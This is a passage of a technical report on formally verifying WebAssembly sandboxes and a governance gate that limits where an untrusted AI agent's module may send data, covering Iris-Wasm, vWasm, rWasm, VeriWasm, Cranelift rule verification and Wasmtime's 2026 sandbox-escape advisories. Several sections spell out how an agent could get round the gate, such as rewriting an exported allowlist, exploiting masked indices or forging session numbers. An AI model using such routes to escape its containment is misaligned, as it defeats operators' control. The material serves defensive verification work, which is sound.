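The rules above work for code that the prover can go through instruction by instruction. For an unknown agent, the proof needs a specification that every validated module meets. Rao and colleagues construct one with a logical relation, which defines for each type the condition that anything of that type must meet to be safe to share with unknown code.

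| Object | Condition for being safe to share |
|---|---|
| Number | It has the right format, such as 32 bits. |
| Memory | Its bytes exist and may take any values at any time. |
| Table | Every function in it is safe to share. |
| Function | Given safe arguments, it runs safely, and any ordinary result is safe. |
| Instance | Everything it lists is safe to share. |

Numbers are harmless even though guests use them as addresses, because the instance determines which memory an address refers to. The condition for memory is generous for the opposite reason: a module with access to a memory can overwrite all of it, so no stronger condition would survive. For a function f that takes arguments of type A and returns results of type B, the condition is roughly:

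for every safe a of type A: wp (call f with a) {w. w is a trap, or w is safe at type B}

The full version also covers host calls that are still waiting for an answer.

The central result, the fundamental theorem of the logical relation, is that any code the validator accepts runs safely when given a safe instance and safe arguments, and any value it returns is safe. The proof covers each way the validator can accept code, with a case for each kind of instruction.

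For a store instruction, the validator has established that the module has a memory, which is assumed to be safe to share and so may hold any bytes. The condition still holds after a store within bounds changes some of those bytes, and a store out of bounds traps, which is also allowed. For an ordinary call, the validator has checked the argument types, and the function is safe because it is in the instance. A call through a table either traps or reaches a function that is safe by the table's condition. The proof extends to longer programs by passing the safe results of each piece to the next.

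From this, Rao and colleagues derive a theorem: if the host instantiates a validated module and everything the module imports is safe to share, then the new instance and every function it exports are safe too. In the proofs, which are in logsem's *Iris-Wasm* repository, anyone applying the theorem must show that imported functions, tables and memories are safe to share, but the theorem's own proof covers global variables.

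Robust safety follows from the frame rule, the central rule of separation logic. When a known module with a private memory calls an unknown function, the function's specification does not mention that memory, because the function is safe without access to it. The prover can therefore set aside ownership of the memory during the call and take it back afterwards, with the memory unchanged. The unknown code needs no inspection beyond validation.

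This definition of WebAssembly does not include files or networks. The theorem protects the memories and tables of other modules, and every effect on the outside world has to go through `call_host`. Applying the theorem to a real runtime requires assuming that the runtime follows the definition, including that none of its instructions write directly to a disk.

### An adversary next to a stack

Rao and colleagues try the method on a module that keeps stacks of integers in its memory. A known client creates a stack, pushes two numbers, uses `map` to apply a function from an unknown module to each, and stores the stack's length in a global variable. If the unknown module imports nothing, validates, and meets some syntactic restrictions, the program either traps or ends with the stored length equal to 2. The unknown function can determine the new values of the elements but cannot push or pop.

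This adversary cannot call the stack functions, whereas an agent must be able to call something. In a second scenario, the unknown module imports `new_stack`, `push` and `pop`. The prover must now show that these functions are safe for every integer an adversary might pass. A stack is represented by its address, so an adversary can call `push` with an address where no stack begins, and `push` must check the address when it runs. With such checks, Rao and colleagues prove that the memory always contains well-formed stacks, whatever the adversary calls.

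The checks do not stop an adversary from passing the address of someone else's stack. Legoupil and colleagues point out that integers can be forged, so a client's stack is safe only if adversaries have no access to the stack functions. A governance layer that identified agents by a session number would have the same weakness, because one agent could pass another's number and use the other agent's permissions.

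### A gate in front of `send`

The following example is the report's own sketch, and nobody has checked it in a proof assistant. It applies the method to a small governance layer, a gate module between an unknown agent module and the host function `send`. To keep the code short, destinations are numbers and each call sends one 32-bit word.

```
(module
  (import "host" "send"
    (func $send (param i32 i32)))
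  (memory 1)
  (data (i32.const 7) "\01")
  (func (export "guarded_send")
    (param $dest i32) (param $word i32)
    (if (i32.eq (i32.load8_u (local.get $dest))
                (i32.const 1))
      (then (call $send (local.get $dest)
                        (local.get $word))))))
```

The gate's private memory is the allowlist. If byte d is 1, the agent may send to destination d. All bytes start at zero except byte 7, so only destination 7 is allowed. The host instantiates the gate and gives it `send`. The host then instantiates the agent module, gives it `guarded_send` as its only import, and starts it.

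The host language of Iris-Wasm has no network, so the prover has to add `send` as a sixth action. The prover can conveniently build the policy into `send` by giving it a next step only if the destination is 7. A forbidden send would then leave the program stuck, and a proof in the logic shows that the program never gets stuck. This proof covers the whole run, whereas a condition on the final result would miss an agent that sends a forbidden message and then loops forever. The real `send` would transmit to any destination, but the proof shows that the program never passes it a forbidden one.

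The invariant is a condition that the gate restores whenever it hands control back to the agent. With m as the position of the gate's memory in the store, it is:

I = m ↦[0] a₀ ∗ m ↦[1] a₁ ∗ … ∗ m ↦[65535] a₆₅₅₃₅, where a₇ = 1 and every other aᵢ = 0

The proof has four obligations:

1. I holds at the start. The instantiation lemma gives the prover ownership of every byte of the new memory, with the initial data in place.
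2. `guarded_send` is safe to share. For every pair of integers, it must run safely and leave I true.
3. `guarded_send` is the agent's only import. This is a fact about the host code that links the modules.
4. The real `send` fits its description in the model. It must not write to the gate's memory, for example.

The second obligation has three cases. If the destination is 65,536 or more, the load is out of bounds and the gate traps before calling `send`. If the byte is 0, the gate returns without calling `send`. If the byte is 1, the invariant I implies that the destination is 7, so the host action has a next step. The gate never writes to its memory, so the invariant still holds afterwards. The theorem about whole modules then covers the agent, which may call `guarded_send` any number of times with any arguments.

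Suppose the gate also exported its memory and the host passed it to the agent. The prover would have to show that the memory is safe to share, meaning that it may hold any bytes at any time. That requires giving up ownership of the bytes, and without ownership the prover cannot maintain I. The gap in the proof matches a real attack, in which the agent writes 1 at index 8 and then calls `guarded_send` with destination 8. Mediation is complete because the check still runs on the right arguments, but it approves the call because the agent was able to change the memory it reads.

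If the agent received `send` itself, the prover would have to show that `send` is safe for every pair of integers, and it is not safe for destination 8. The proof would also fail if `send` were in a function table that the agent can use, because every function in a shared table must be safe to share.

The second obligation also catches mistakes that counting checks would miss. If a developer typed `$word` instead of `$dest` as the first argument of `send`, the gate would still run its check exactly once per call, so Son's original harness, which counted visits to the gateway, would accept the code. The proof would fail, because checking `$dest` establishes nothing about `$word`.

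Real messages are longer than one word, but a WebAssembly 1.0 module can have at most one memory, so this gate cannot keep a private memory and also import the agent's memory to read them. The agent could send each message word by word, or a host function could copy it, but that function would add to the host code that has to be verified. Compiling the gate and the agent into a single module would avoid copying but lose the protection, since both would share one linear memory. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many classic memory attacks still succeed inside a module.

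### What lies outside the theorem

The results apply to WebAssembly's language definition, and Legoupil and colleagues state that users still have to trust the runtime. A miscompilation like the one described earlier could let the agent overwrite the allowlist. The vWasm project, which a later section covers, proves isolation for machine code.

Legoupil and colleagues also assume that the host does not interfere with the guest's memories, local variables or control flow, and they enforce this by restricting the host language in their model. An ordinary host program has no such restriction and can write anywhere in a guest's memory. The WaVe project takes up the separate task of verifying real host functions.

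The definition of WebAssembly also has no clock. A run is a sequence of steps without durations, so the logic cannot express what an agent reveals by waiting before a permitted call. Version 1.0 has no threads either, so the race between two guest threads described earlier cannot occur in the model.

The logical relation establishes integrity, meaning that unknown code cannot change what it does not own, but it does not establish secrecy. Suppose the gate exported one more function, which returned the byte at any index. The function changes nothing, so every obligation would still hold, yet the agent could read the whole allowlist and any password stored in the same memory. Proving secrecy requires comparing runs, and the relation describes only one run at a time. Legoupil and colleagues suggest extending the work with a relation between pairs of runs, but they consider a definition of WebAssembly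 that faithfully captures confidentiality to be outside their scope. *Wanilla* (2025) separately presents an analysis for noninterference, the property that secret inputs do not influence public outputs.

### From single modules to shared memory

Program logics for WebAssembly began with Wasm Logic, which Watt, Maksimović and colleagues (2018) present in *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly*. They used it to verify a small B-tree library (B-trees are a data structure common in databases) and checked the logic itself in about 10,400 lines of Isabelle. Wasm Logic covers single, self-contained modules without imported functions or calls through tables, so the question of bypass does not arise because these modules have no `send` to call.

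Adding imports, the host and unknown code took a lot of work. The Iris-Wasm development is 51,497 lines long. Verifying the stack module, which is 637 bytes in binary form, takes around 3,800 lines, or about six lines of proof per byte. Rao and colleagues attribute some of this to a lack of automation. The gate is much smaller than the stack module, but a production governance layer with a parser, rate limits and a dozen policies would be much larger.

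Iris-MSWasm extends the logic to MSWasm, a proposed version of WebAssembly in which modules can share part of a memory. A program refers to the shared part through a handle, an unforgeable pointer that carries its own bounds. Every access through a handle checks the bounds and whether the memory is still allocated. In the main example, known code allocates eight bytes, stores the number 42 in the first four and passes an unknown function a handle for the other four. Legoupil and colleagues prove that if the program finishes, it either traps or reads back 42.

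Another version of the stack example uses handles in place of addresses. The adversary can now call the stack functions but cannot alter the client's stack, because it never receives the handle. Handles remove the weakness of forgeable session numbers, and a gate could accept a handle that covers exactly the bytes of one message.

Formalising the design also exposed errors in it. In the original description, one bounds check used "less than" where it needed "at most", so a program that allocated n bytes could not read a value n bytes long. Another check, on handles for part of a region, was too loose, which matters because isolation depends on bounds checks. Both were minor slips in a written definition.

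### Keeping up with the standard

The mechanised definitions of WebAssembly have followed the standard more closely than the program logics have. In *Progressful Interpreters for Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, Rao, Radziuk and colleagues (2025) extended WasmCert-Coq to WebAssembly 2.0 and corrected several errors they found in the new version's type system. An October 2025 talk, *Updating WasmCert-Isabelle to WebAssembly 2.0*, reports the same update for the Isabelle version. WebAssembly 3.0 had already been announced on 17 September 2025, according to the reference list of *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026), a paper on WebAssembly in avionics.

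Iris-Wasm still supported only WebAssembly 1.0 when Legoupil (2025) presented it in October 2025, although researchers had used it as a starting point for logics about experimental extensions, including MSWasm. In 2023, Rao and colleagues expected version 2.0 to be easy to support, since they already handled several tables per module and considered the new references to host objects trivial to add. They may well be right, but the fundamental theorem needs a case for every instruction, and some of the instructions new in version 2.0 matter for isolation, such as those that let guest code change a table without the host's help. Until someone proves the new cases, an operator who wants the theorem to apply has to reject agent modules that use anything beyond version 1.0.

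Other researchers are trying to remove the manual work. In *CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs*, Yagi, Sakayori and Kobayashi (2026) translate a program into constrained Horn clauses, logical implications that a solver can process without human help. Each instruction gets a predicate that relates the state before it to the state when the function returns and to a flag for whether the run was safe. Reaching an instruction named `unreachable`, which compilers place where execution should never arrive, sets the flag to 0. A function call gets two kinds of clause. One continues the run from the state the called function left if it returned safely, and the other marks the whole run as unsafe if it did not. The solver then tries to determine whether any run can end with the flag at 0.

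With the better of two solvers and a limit of 300 seconds per program, the tool answered correctly for 56 of 90 small programs, timed out on 22 and raised false alarms on 12. Most of the programs were written in C and compiled to between 213 and 1,511 bytes, so they are comparable in size to the stack module that took 3,800 lines to verify by hand. A "safe" verdict is weaker evidence than that manual proof, because it depends on the solver and on the soundness of the translation, which Yagi and colleagues conjecture but have not yet proved. The translation also handles only 32-bit integers and does not model out-of-bounds traps.

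A tool like this could eventually prove the gate's second obligation. A user would replace `send` with a function that executes `unreachable` for any destination other than 7, then have the solver search for a violation. At present the gate would probably cause a false alarm, because the tool treats unsupported instructions as `unreachable` and does not support single-byte loads. Even a perfect version would need the code of every function in the program, including the agent's. Extending the proof from one known program to every possible agent would still require a result like the fundamental theorem.

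## vWasm: carrying isolation down to machine code

The proof sketched for the gate in front of `send` does not cover the machine code that the runtime produces from the agent's module. Machine code has no linear memory or instances, only instructions that read and write numbered addresses. On an x86-64 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers, a load instruction can read from any address in the host's process, including those that hold the host's data. The guest therefore stays inside its array only if the compiler emits code that keeps it there.

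A bug in the Cranelift compiler shows how small such an error can be. A WebAssembly index has 32 bits, and the compiled code must widen it to 64 bits, filling the upper half with zeros, before adding it to the address where the array starts. NVD's *CVE-2021-32629*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how version 0.73 could instead fill the upper half with copies of the index's top bit, as if the index were a signed number. Index 4,294,967,280 then becomes −16, and the guest reaches memory 16 bytes before its array. Other indices let it reach as far as 2 GiB before the array.

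Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, list similar flaws in the engines of Safari and Chrome. They respond with vWasm, a compiler from WebAssembly to x86-64 with a machine-checked proof that its output cannot leave the sandbox.

### The sandboxing theorem

vWasm works in three stages. A frontend translates WebAssembly into a simpler intermediate code, a sandboxing pass rewrites that code so that it cannot leave its memory, and a printer writes out the result in assembly language. The theorem is about the sandboxing pass. The frontend needs no proof, because the pass makes whatever it receives safe, even a program that the frontend has garbled. The printer runs after the pass, so its users have to trust it, but it mostly turns each instruction into a line of text, which makes it fairly easy to audit.

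Bosamiya and colleagues wrote vWasm in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. Their proof relies on a model of the part of x86-64 that vWasm uses. Each state of the model records the registers, the memory, the stack, the current position in the code and a field named `ok`, which keeps the value AllOk as long as nothing invalid has happened. An access outside the memory allocated to the module is invalid. Slightly simplified, the theorem is:

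for every program c, if sandbox(c) = c′, then for every permitted starting state s and every n ≥ 0: ok(run(c′, s, n)) = AllOk

Here run(c′, s, n) is the state after n steps. A starting state is permitted if it is AllOk, has a sandbox of reasonable size and begins at a valid place in the code. The compiler may also reject c, for example if c calls a function that does not exist.

In words, the compiled machine code reads and writes only the memory allocated to the module, and control stays in the module's own code except for calls through the host's interface. The theorem holds for every c, including one written by an attacker, and for every n, so it also covers programs that never stop.

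### One byte, from index to address

Suppose a module has a sandbox of 65,536 bytes that starts at address 5,000,000,000, and the guest reads one byte at index i. vWasm confines most accesses to linear memory with a bitwise AND, which in this case keeps the lowest 16 bits of the index and clears the rest:

address = 5,000,000,000 + (i AND 65,535)

| Index i | i AND 65,535 | Address |
|---:|---:|---:|
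| 1,024 | 1,024 | 5,000,001,024 |
| 65,543 | 7 | 5,000,000,007 |
| 4,294,967,295 | 65,535 | 5,000,065,535 |

No index produces an address outside the sandbox. (A read of several bytes that began at the last index would run past the end, so a compiler has to bound wider accesses more tightly or leave spare room.)

A guest that could jump past the AND, directly to the load instruction, would read from an unconfined address. To rule this out, Bosamiya and colleagues divide the code into groups of instructions and prove that control enters each group only at its start and leaves only at its end. Each group contains the checks its own accesses need, so a run that enters a group in an AllOk state also leaves it in an AllOk state, and the same holds over any number of groups.

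Jumps to a fixed place are easy to handle in this proof. Function returns and calls through tables take more work because the program computes their targets as it runs. Misaligned jumps are another hazard, according to MIT CSAIL lecture notes on the vWasm approach. Instructions on x86-64 vary in length, so if a jump landed in the middle of one, the processor would interpret the remaining bytes as a different instruction.

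The behavior in the second row of the table differs from the WebAssembly standard, which requires a trap at index 65,543. Bosamiya and colleagues accept this because the guest can damage only its own memory, and they say a modified vWasm could stop the program instead.

The difference hardly matters for an untrusted agent, but it would break the gate described earlier, whose proof relies on a trap for every destination from 65,536 up. Suppose vWasm compiled the gate with a 65,536-byte sandbox and masked this load. An agent could request destination 65,543. The gate would read byte 7, find the 1 that permits destination 7, and call `send` with 65,543, which the operator never allowed. The sandboxing theorem would still hold, since every access stayed inside the sandbox. To be safe under vWasm, the gate would need its own check that the destination is below 65,536.

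### Safe but not necessarily correct

A correct compiler produces machine code that does what the source program specifies. Sandbox safety limits only what the machine code can reach, so a compiler that calculated 2 + 3 as 6 could still satisfy the theorem. Using a fuzzer, a tool that generates random test programs, Bosamiya and colleagues found more than 15 errors in vWasm that gave wrong results. None of them threatened the sandbox.

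For WebAssembly, compiler correctness is a stronger property than sandbox safety. The standard defines what every valid program does, apart from some details of floating-point arithmetic, so a correct compiler, together with a proof that the language confines programs, would also give a safe sandbox. This doesn't work for C, where a program that overruns an array has no defined behaviour for a correct compiler to preserve.

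Proving only sandbox safety saves a lot of work. The developers can add any optimisation to the frontend without proving anything about it, and the theorem does not need a formal definition of WebAssembly. vWasm took about two person-years, including the proofs. The team's USENIX article puts the project at about 15,000 lines of F*, of which about 3,500 prove the theorem. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"), by Johnson, Thien and colleagues, reports that the proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, took 100,000 lines and six person-years. The two compilers differ too much for an exact comparison.

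The weaker property is enough for the agent's own code. The operator wants a guarantee that holds for every possible agent, and such a guarantee still holds if a faulty frontend turns one agent program into another. For the agent, vWasm's theorem can therefore replace both the confinement premise and the faithful-runtime premise. If the governance layer is itself a WebAssembly module, it also needs a correct compiler, because the operator depends on what that particular program does.

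Bosamiya and colleagues assume that the host does not give the guest overly permissive functions, and they exclude side channels and denial of service. *WaVe*, by Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, deals with the runtime that provides those functions.

### rWasm and the Rust compiler

The same team built a second compiler, rWasm, which relies on Rust's memory safety. It translates a WebAssembly module into Rust source code, which the ordinary Rust compiler then compiles. The module becomes a data structure that holds its global variables and its linear memory, a resizable array of bytes. A declaration in the generated code makes the Rust compiler reject any use of `unsafe`, the keyword that lets programmers bypass Rust's memory rules. If Rust's memory safety holds, the compiled guest can access only the memory it was given. By default, an access beyond the end of the array stops the program,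 so the gate would refuse destination 65,543 here.

The argument for rWasm is informal, and the paper's repository, Secure Foundations Lab's *provably-safe-sandboxing-wasm-usenix22*, calls the compiler "informally-verified". Bosamiya and colleagues concede that nobody has yet proved safe Rust memory-safe, but they argue that heavy industrial use has tested it well.

vWasm and rWasm have almost entirely different trusted bases. The trusted base of vWasm contains F*, its automatic solver Z3, OCaml (into which F* translates the compiler), the x86-64 model, the theorem's statement, the printer and the assembler. The trusted base of rWasm is essentially the Rust compiler and the library code that allocates memory. It excludes rWasm's own code because the Rust compiler would reject any unsafe code that rWasm generated.

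Bosamiya and colleagues leave the choice to the user. Rust's compiler has many more users than vWasm, and its developers treat every hole in the type system as a security flaw. But Johnson and colleagues point out that errors in generated code rarely cause harm in ordinary use because only very unusual programs trigger them. An attacker who can write the input to a sandboxing compiler can search for such programs, so years of reliable ordinary use are weaker evidence of safety against hostile agents than they first appear.

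rWasm also makes it easy to add inline reference monitors, which are checks inside the guest's compiled code. The existing ones record function calls, instructions or memory accesses, and none takes more than 75 lines to implement.

### Speed and effort

Bosamiya and colleagues measured execution time on PolyBench-C, a set of 30 numerical programs. They compiled each program to WebAssembly and ran it between 10 and 1,000 times under each of nine runtime configurations. They then divided the mean time by that of the same C program compiled directly to x86-64. The comparison included two interpreters, which execute WebAssembly without compiling it first. A separate test converted images with two sandboxed libraries.

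| | vWasm | rWasm |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBench-C, against other compilers | 3.5 to 7.5 times slower | 3% to 26% slower than three of them; WAVM almost twice as fast |
| Image conversion, against native code | 3.8 times slower | 1.3 times slower |
| Mean compilation time on PolyBench-C | 16 seconds | 137 seconds |
| Development effort | two person-years | one person-month |

vWasm was still two to three times faster than the interpreters on average. Turning off its sandboxing pass changed the run time by only 0.2%, so most of the slowness comes from the simple, unverified frontend, which the developers could improve without touching the proof. The 0.2% is a fraction of a slow program's run time, however, and the same checks would probably take a larger share in a well-optimised one.

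Numerical programs are also poor benchmarks for agents that spend most of their time waiting for web services or a language model. Compilation time may matter more than execution speed for an agent that writes a new program at every step. rWasm's compilation time of 137 seconds would be impractical for that use, although the Rust compiler accounts for nearly all of it.

One of the libraries in the image test had a known buffer overflow. A malicious file crashed the native version in an attacker-controlled state. Under both vWasm and rWasm, the module stopped and control returned safely to the host program.

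### VeriWasm: checking the finished code

In 2021, Johnson and colleagues took the opposite approach with VeriWasm, which leaves the compiler unverified and checks each binary that it produces. The compiler in question was Lucet, which the cloud company Fastly used to run its customers' code. Lucet gave each guest a region of 8 GB, with 4 GB of usable memory followed by 4 GB that the hardware blocks access to. A typical read compiles to two instructions:

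```
mov eax, eax                  ; keep the low 32 bits of the index
mov rsi, [rdi + rax + 0x48]   ; read from linear memory
```

The register `rdi` holds the address where the guest's linear memory starts. VeriWasm goes through the code and labels each register, marking `rdi` as that starting address and, after the first instruction, `rax` as bounded, meaning below 2³². The constant 0x48, or 72, is also bounded. Two offsets below 4 GB add up to less than 8 GB, so the read must hit either usable memory or the blocked area, where the hardware stops it. If any path through the function could leave `rax` unbounded, VeriWasm would reject the binary. It applies similar analyses to the stack, the global variables and the targets of jumps and calls.

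Johnson and colleagues proved the analysis sound in Coq, using a simplified language of 19 instructions that represents what Lucet generates:

verify(p) = safe ⇒ p never gets stuck

In this language, a program that breaks isolation gets stuck. The model and proof took about 1,800 lines, and the work uncovered several omissions in early versions of the tool. One version did not check that `rdi` still held the start of memory when one function called another.

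VeriWasm detected all 11 bugs collected from earlier sandboxes and compilers. It raised no false alarms on 119 modules of real and benchmark code, 103 of them from Fastly's customers. The median check took 1.7 seconds, but the slowest took about three minutes.

Yet VeriWasm missed the Cranelift bug described at the start of this section, which also affected Lucet. Bosamiya and colleagues attribute this to a mistake in how VeriWasm's specification handled signed numbers. The miss could have been serious because, in the layout that Johnson and colleagues describe, Lucet stored the address of the guest's global variables exactly 16 bytes before linear memory. A guest that could overwrite that address through index 4,294,967,280 could make its later accesses to global variables reach other parts of the host's process.

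The proof was valid for its model of the machine, but the model was wrong, and the same could happen to vWasm. vWasm's model can be simpler because its developers choose which instructions the compiler emits, whereas a checker has to handle whatever another team's compiler produces. VeriWasm also relies on an unverified disassembler and an unverified translation into the 19-instruction language. Its proof covers a Coq version of the analysis, while the tool itself is about 3,000 lines of Rust.

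### When to check the output

Checking the output makes most sense when the compiler is large, changes often and belongs to someone else. The compiler's developers can then rewrite an optimisation without updating a proof, as long as the checker can still verify the result. Because the checker examines the final binary, it can catch errors from any earlier stage, and it adds nothing to the program's run time.

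However, a checker must sometimes reject safe code, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stays in bounds. VeriWasm looks for the patterns that Lucet produces, so a new optimisation could cause false alarms. A verified compiler avoids this by inserting checks that have been proved sufficient. It also suits agents that need to run new code immediately, since the proof is finished before their code arrives. Johnson and colleagues consider VeriWasm too slow for compilers that translate code just before running it, but fast enough to check nightly builds at Fastly and for Firefox.

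The methods can be combined. For example, if an operator ran a sound checker on vWasm's output, an error in the printer alone could no longer break the sandbox.

### Little sign of current use

Johnson and colleagues describe deploying VeriWasm at Fastly, but the tool was built for the Lucet compiler, which has been discontinued. The Bytecode Alliance archived its *Lucet* repository in March 2022 and directs users to Wasmtime, whose output VeriWasm as published cannot check without further work. VeriWasm's last release was in October 2021, according to Lib.rs' *VeriWasm* (2021), and the last recorded change to PLSysSec's *VeriWasm* (2020) repository was in March 2023.

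The source code of vWasm and rWasm, both developed by Secure Foundations Lab, is still public. As of late 2024, neither repository had been updated since at least March of that year. There is no public evidence that any agent system uses either one.

Wasmtime's developers tried to build output checking into the compiler. Chris Fallin (username cfallin) proposed a scheme, inspired by VeriWasm, in which Cranelift attaches facts to values, such as an upper limit on an index. A checker then confirms those facts in the machine instructions, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from the finished binary. This would have removed most of Cranelift from the trusted base for memory isolation. By November 2023, a pull request that Fallin posted in *Stream* (2023), an archive of the project's messages, covered every kind of bounds check for linear memory on two processor families. In *Full Stack Correctness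 in Wasm*, Fallin (2025) still described the work as in progress, with one challenge unsolved. In March 2026, he proposed in *Stream* (2026) that Wasmtime remove the feature. The next section covers a separate effort to verify Cranelift's translation rules.

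## Wasmtime in April 2026: sandbox escapes in a partly verified runtime

Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, produces machine code by applying a large set of translation rules. By late 2025, researchers had proved that nearly all the rules WebAssembly 1.0 needs on one family of processors were correct. On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed two errors that could let a guest escape its sandbox. One of the errors was in a rule of this kind, but the proofs applied to an earlier version of the rules.

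### How a solver checks a translation rule

Cranelift first translates a WebAssembly module into processor-independent intermediate code. It then replaces patterns in that code with machine instructions, a step called lowering. According to *CLIR* (2026), a paper on testing Cranelift with generated programs, developers write the replacements in a small language named ISLE, with separate files for each processor family.

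VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection*, present Crocus, a tool that checks these rules one at a time. One of their examples concerns `cls`, an instruction that counts how many bits directly after the first bit of a number are equal to it. For the 8-bit number 11111100, the answer is 5. AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor family, can count only in 32 or 64 bits, so Cranelift has to widen the number first. A faulty version of the rule did this with zeros:

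```
(rule
  (lower (has_type I8 (cls x)))
  (a64_sub_imm I32
    (a64_cls I32 (zext32 x))
    24))
```

The second line is the pattern, a `cls` on an 8-bit value x. The rest is the replacement, which puts 24 zeros in front of x, runs a 32-bit `cls` and subtracts 24 to allow for the padding. This works when x starts with 0. But when x is 11111100, the padded number starts with 24 zeros, so the count is 23 and the result is −1. The corrected rule pads with copies of x's first bit, which gives 29 − 24 = 5.

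To find such errors, Crocus needs a specification of every term in the rule, meaning a formula that relates the term's result to its inputs. It combines the specifications into one claim:

for every x that the rule matches: left(x) = the lowest w bits of right(x)

Here left(x) is the value the intermediate code defines, right(x) is the value the machine instructions leave in a register, and w is the width of the value, 8 in this example. The other bits of the register may hold anything. Crocus uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, to search for an x that makes the claim false. If the solver finds one, such as 11111100, the developer gets it as a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule is correct for every input.

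The claim would also hold trivially if the specifications contradicted each other, because no x would satisfy them all. Crocus therefore first uses the solver to check that the rule applies to at least one input. An optional check looks for a second input. It exposed three rules that almost never matched, so their intended optimisations had no effect in practice.

The same method works for memory addresses. In 2023, Cranelift had a rule for x86-64 processors that merged a small multiplication into a memory access. For a multiplication by 8, the intended and generated addresses were:

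intended: base + (8x mod 2³²)

generated: base + 8x

WebAssembly calculates the index in 32 bits and discards any overflow. The faulty rule widened x to 64 bits before multiplying, so the address kept the overflow and the guest could reach memory up to 34 GB away. The flaw was rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Crocus reproduced it in less than a second.

### From single rules to whole translations

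VanHattum and colleagues applied Crocus to 98 rules for integer operations on AArch64. Crocus verified 86 for every integer width. For another ten, the solver timed out on at least one width, mostly because multiplication and division are hard to solve. The last two failed the strict equality check but met a looser condition that was sufficient where Cranelift used them. The verified rules made up about a fifth of those that Cranelift applied when compiling WebAssembly's official tests. Crocus could not check rules for loads and stores because its specifications could not express effects on memory.

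Its successor, Arrival, can. McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*, describe a load by three facts: whether it happens, at which address, and how many bits it reads. Arrival then requires that

- the machine code loads exactly when the intermediate code does, and
- if they load, the address and the size are the same.

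This avoids modeling the memory's contents, which would slow the solver down. Arrival treats stores the same way, and also checks that the machine code traps exactly when the intermediate code should.

Arrival also follows a translation through all its intermediate steps, which exposed an error that Crocus had missed. Dividing the 8-bit number −128 by −1 gives 128, which does not fit in a signed 8-bit integer, so Cranelift's intermediate code requires a trap. The generated code checked for overflow in 32 bits, where none occurs, and returned a wrong result instead of trapping. VanHattum's team had reported the division as verified, but relied on a handwritten specification of the helper rule that contained the mistake. The error does not threaten WebAssembly sandboxes, since WebAssembly has no 8-bit integers, but it shows how a trusted specification can hide a fault. Arrival relies less on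 such specifications because it derives most of its definitions of machine instructions from Arm's machine-readable description of the processor.

McLoughlin and colleagues checked 10,834 combinations of rules and types and verified all but 27, on which the solver timed out after four hours. They verified all 10,368 combinations that access memory.

These results cover only part of the compiler. They apply to AArch64 but not to x86-64, which most production systems use, because Intel had not yet published a comparable description of its processors. They also leave out WebAssembly's vector instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. Wasmtime inserts bounds checks before lowering, so a proof about lowering can show that the machine code preserves a check but not that an earlier step inserted the right one. The proof also excludes the optimiser that runs before lowering, and it assumes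 that the handwritten specifications of 60 intermediate instructions and 84 helper functions are correct.

### Eleven vulnerabilities in three weeks

In early 2026, Wasmtime developers from Mozilla, UC San Diego, Akamai and F5 spent three weeks using language models to search the runtime for vulnerabilities. They built a system of several AI agents that looked for possible flaws in the code, then tried to confirm each flaw with a working demonstration. They concentrated on the two compilers and the parts of the runtime that use `unsafe` Rust.

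*Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) reports that the search led to 11 of the 12 advisories published that day. A user had found the bug behind the twelfth in ordinary use. The project published three times as many advisories that day as in all of 2025, and the two critical ones doubled its all-time total of critical advisories.

| Where the 11 errors were | Number | Highest severity | Within the scope of Arrival's proofs |
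|---|---:|---|---|
| Cranelift, memory access on AArch64 | 1 | Critical | Yes |
| Cranelift, vector instruction on x86-64 | 1 | Moderate | No |
| Winch compiler | 4 | Critical | No |
| Passing strings between components | 3 | Moderate | No |
| Other runtime code | 2 | Moderate | No |

The searchers found most of the errors in the first week and no new ones after the second. This suggests they had found all that these tools could find with this setup, though other errors may remain. Some of the errors had been in the code for a long time, even though the developers had tested Wasmtime with generated programs for years. Attackers can also use language models, so a lack of reported flaws is less reassuring to operators than it used to be.

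### The address checked and the address used

The critical error in Cranelift affected guests compiled for AArch64. For certain memory accesses, the machine code computed the address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the access itself, and the results could differ. According to the summary in GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package*, the guest could then pass the check with one address and use another. The race between two guest threads described earlier has the same structure, but this mismatch occurs within a single memory access and involves no host function.

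RustSec's *Miscompiled guest heap access enables sandbox escape on aarch64 Cranelift* (2026), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities in Rust software, rates the error 9.0 out of 10. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do, but an attack was possible only under several conditions. According to a copy of the maintainers' advisory in JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, the error affected only AArch64 and only 64-bit linear memories, a newer kind with 64-bit indices.

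It also required the operator to have turned off Wasmtime's protection against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Wasmtime enables this protection by default, so default installations were safe. It also enables 64-bit memories by default, so on AArch64 the Spectre protection was the only safeguard for an operator who had changed no other settings. An operator who turned the protection off for speed would have had no reason to expect that bounds checks depended on it, because its main purpose is to stop a different kind of attack.

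### A model that fell behind the code

Wasmtime's developers introduced the error in version 32.0.0, when they changed the lowering rules. Nobody had updated the formal model to match. Once the developers updated it, the verifier flagged the same error that the language models had found.

So the method could detect the error. Arrival's condition on loads rules out an address that differs between the intermediate code and the machine code. The developers updated the model after they knew about the error, which could have influenced how they wrote the new specifications, but the condition on loads dates from the original research.

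Earlier verification failures in this field came from faulty specifications. VeriWasm's specification mishandled signed numbers, and Crocus relied on an incorrect one for division, so both tools gave wrong results about the code they checked. In April 2026, by contrast, the proof covered code that Wasmtime no longer used. Readers could not have noticed this from the research papers, which remained correct about the version they examined.

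In its own announcement, the Bytecode Alliance presents a limited result as a general one. It lists among its existing security practices that Cranelift "has been formally verified", without mentioning a version or a processor. Further down, it specifies that the verification concerns the lowering rules. An operator who relies on such a statement needs to know which version, processor and settings the proof covers.

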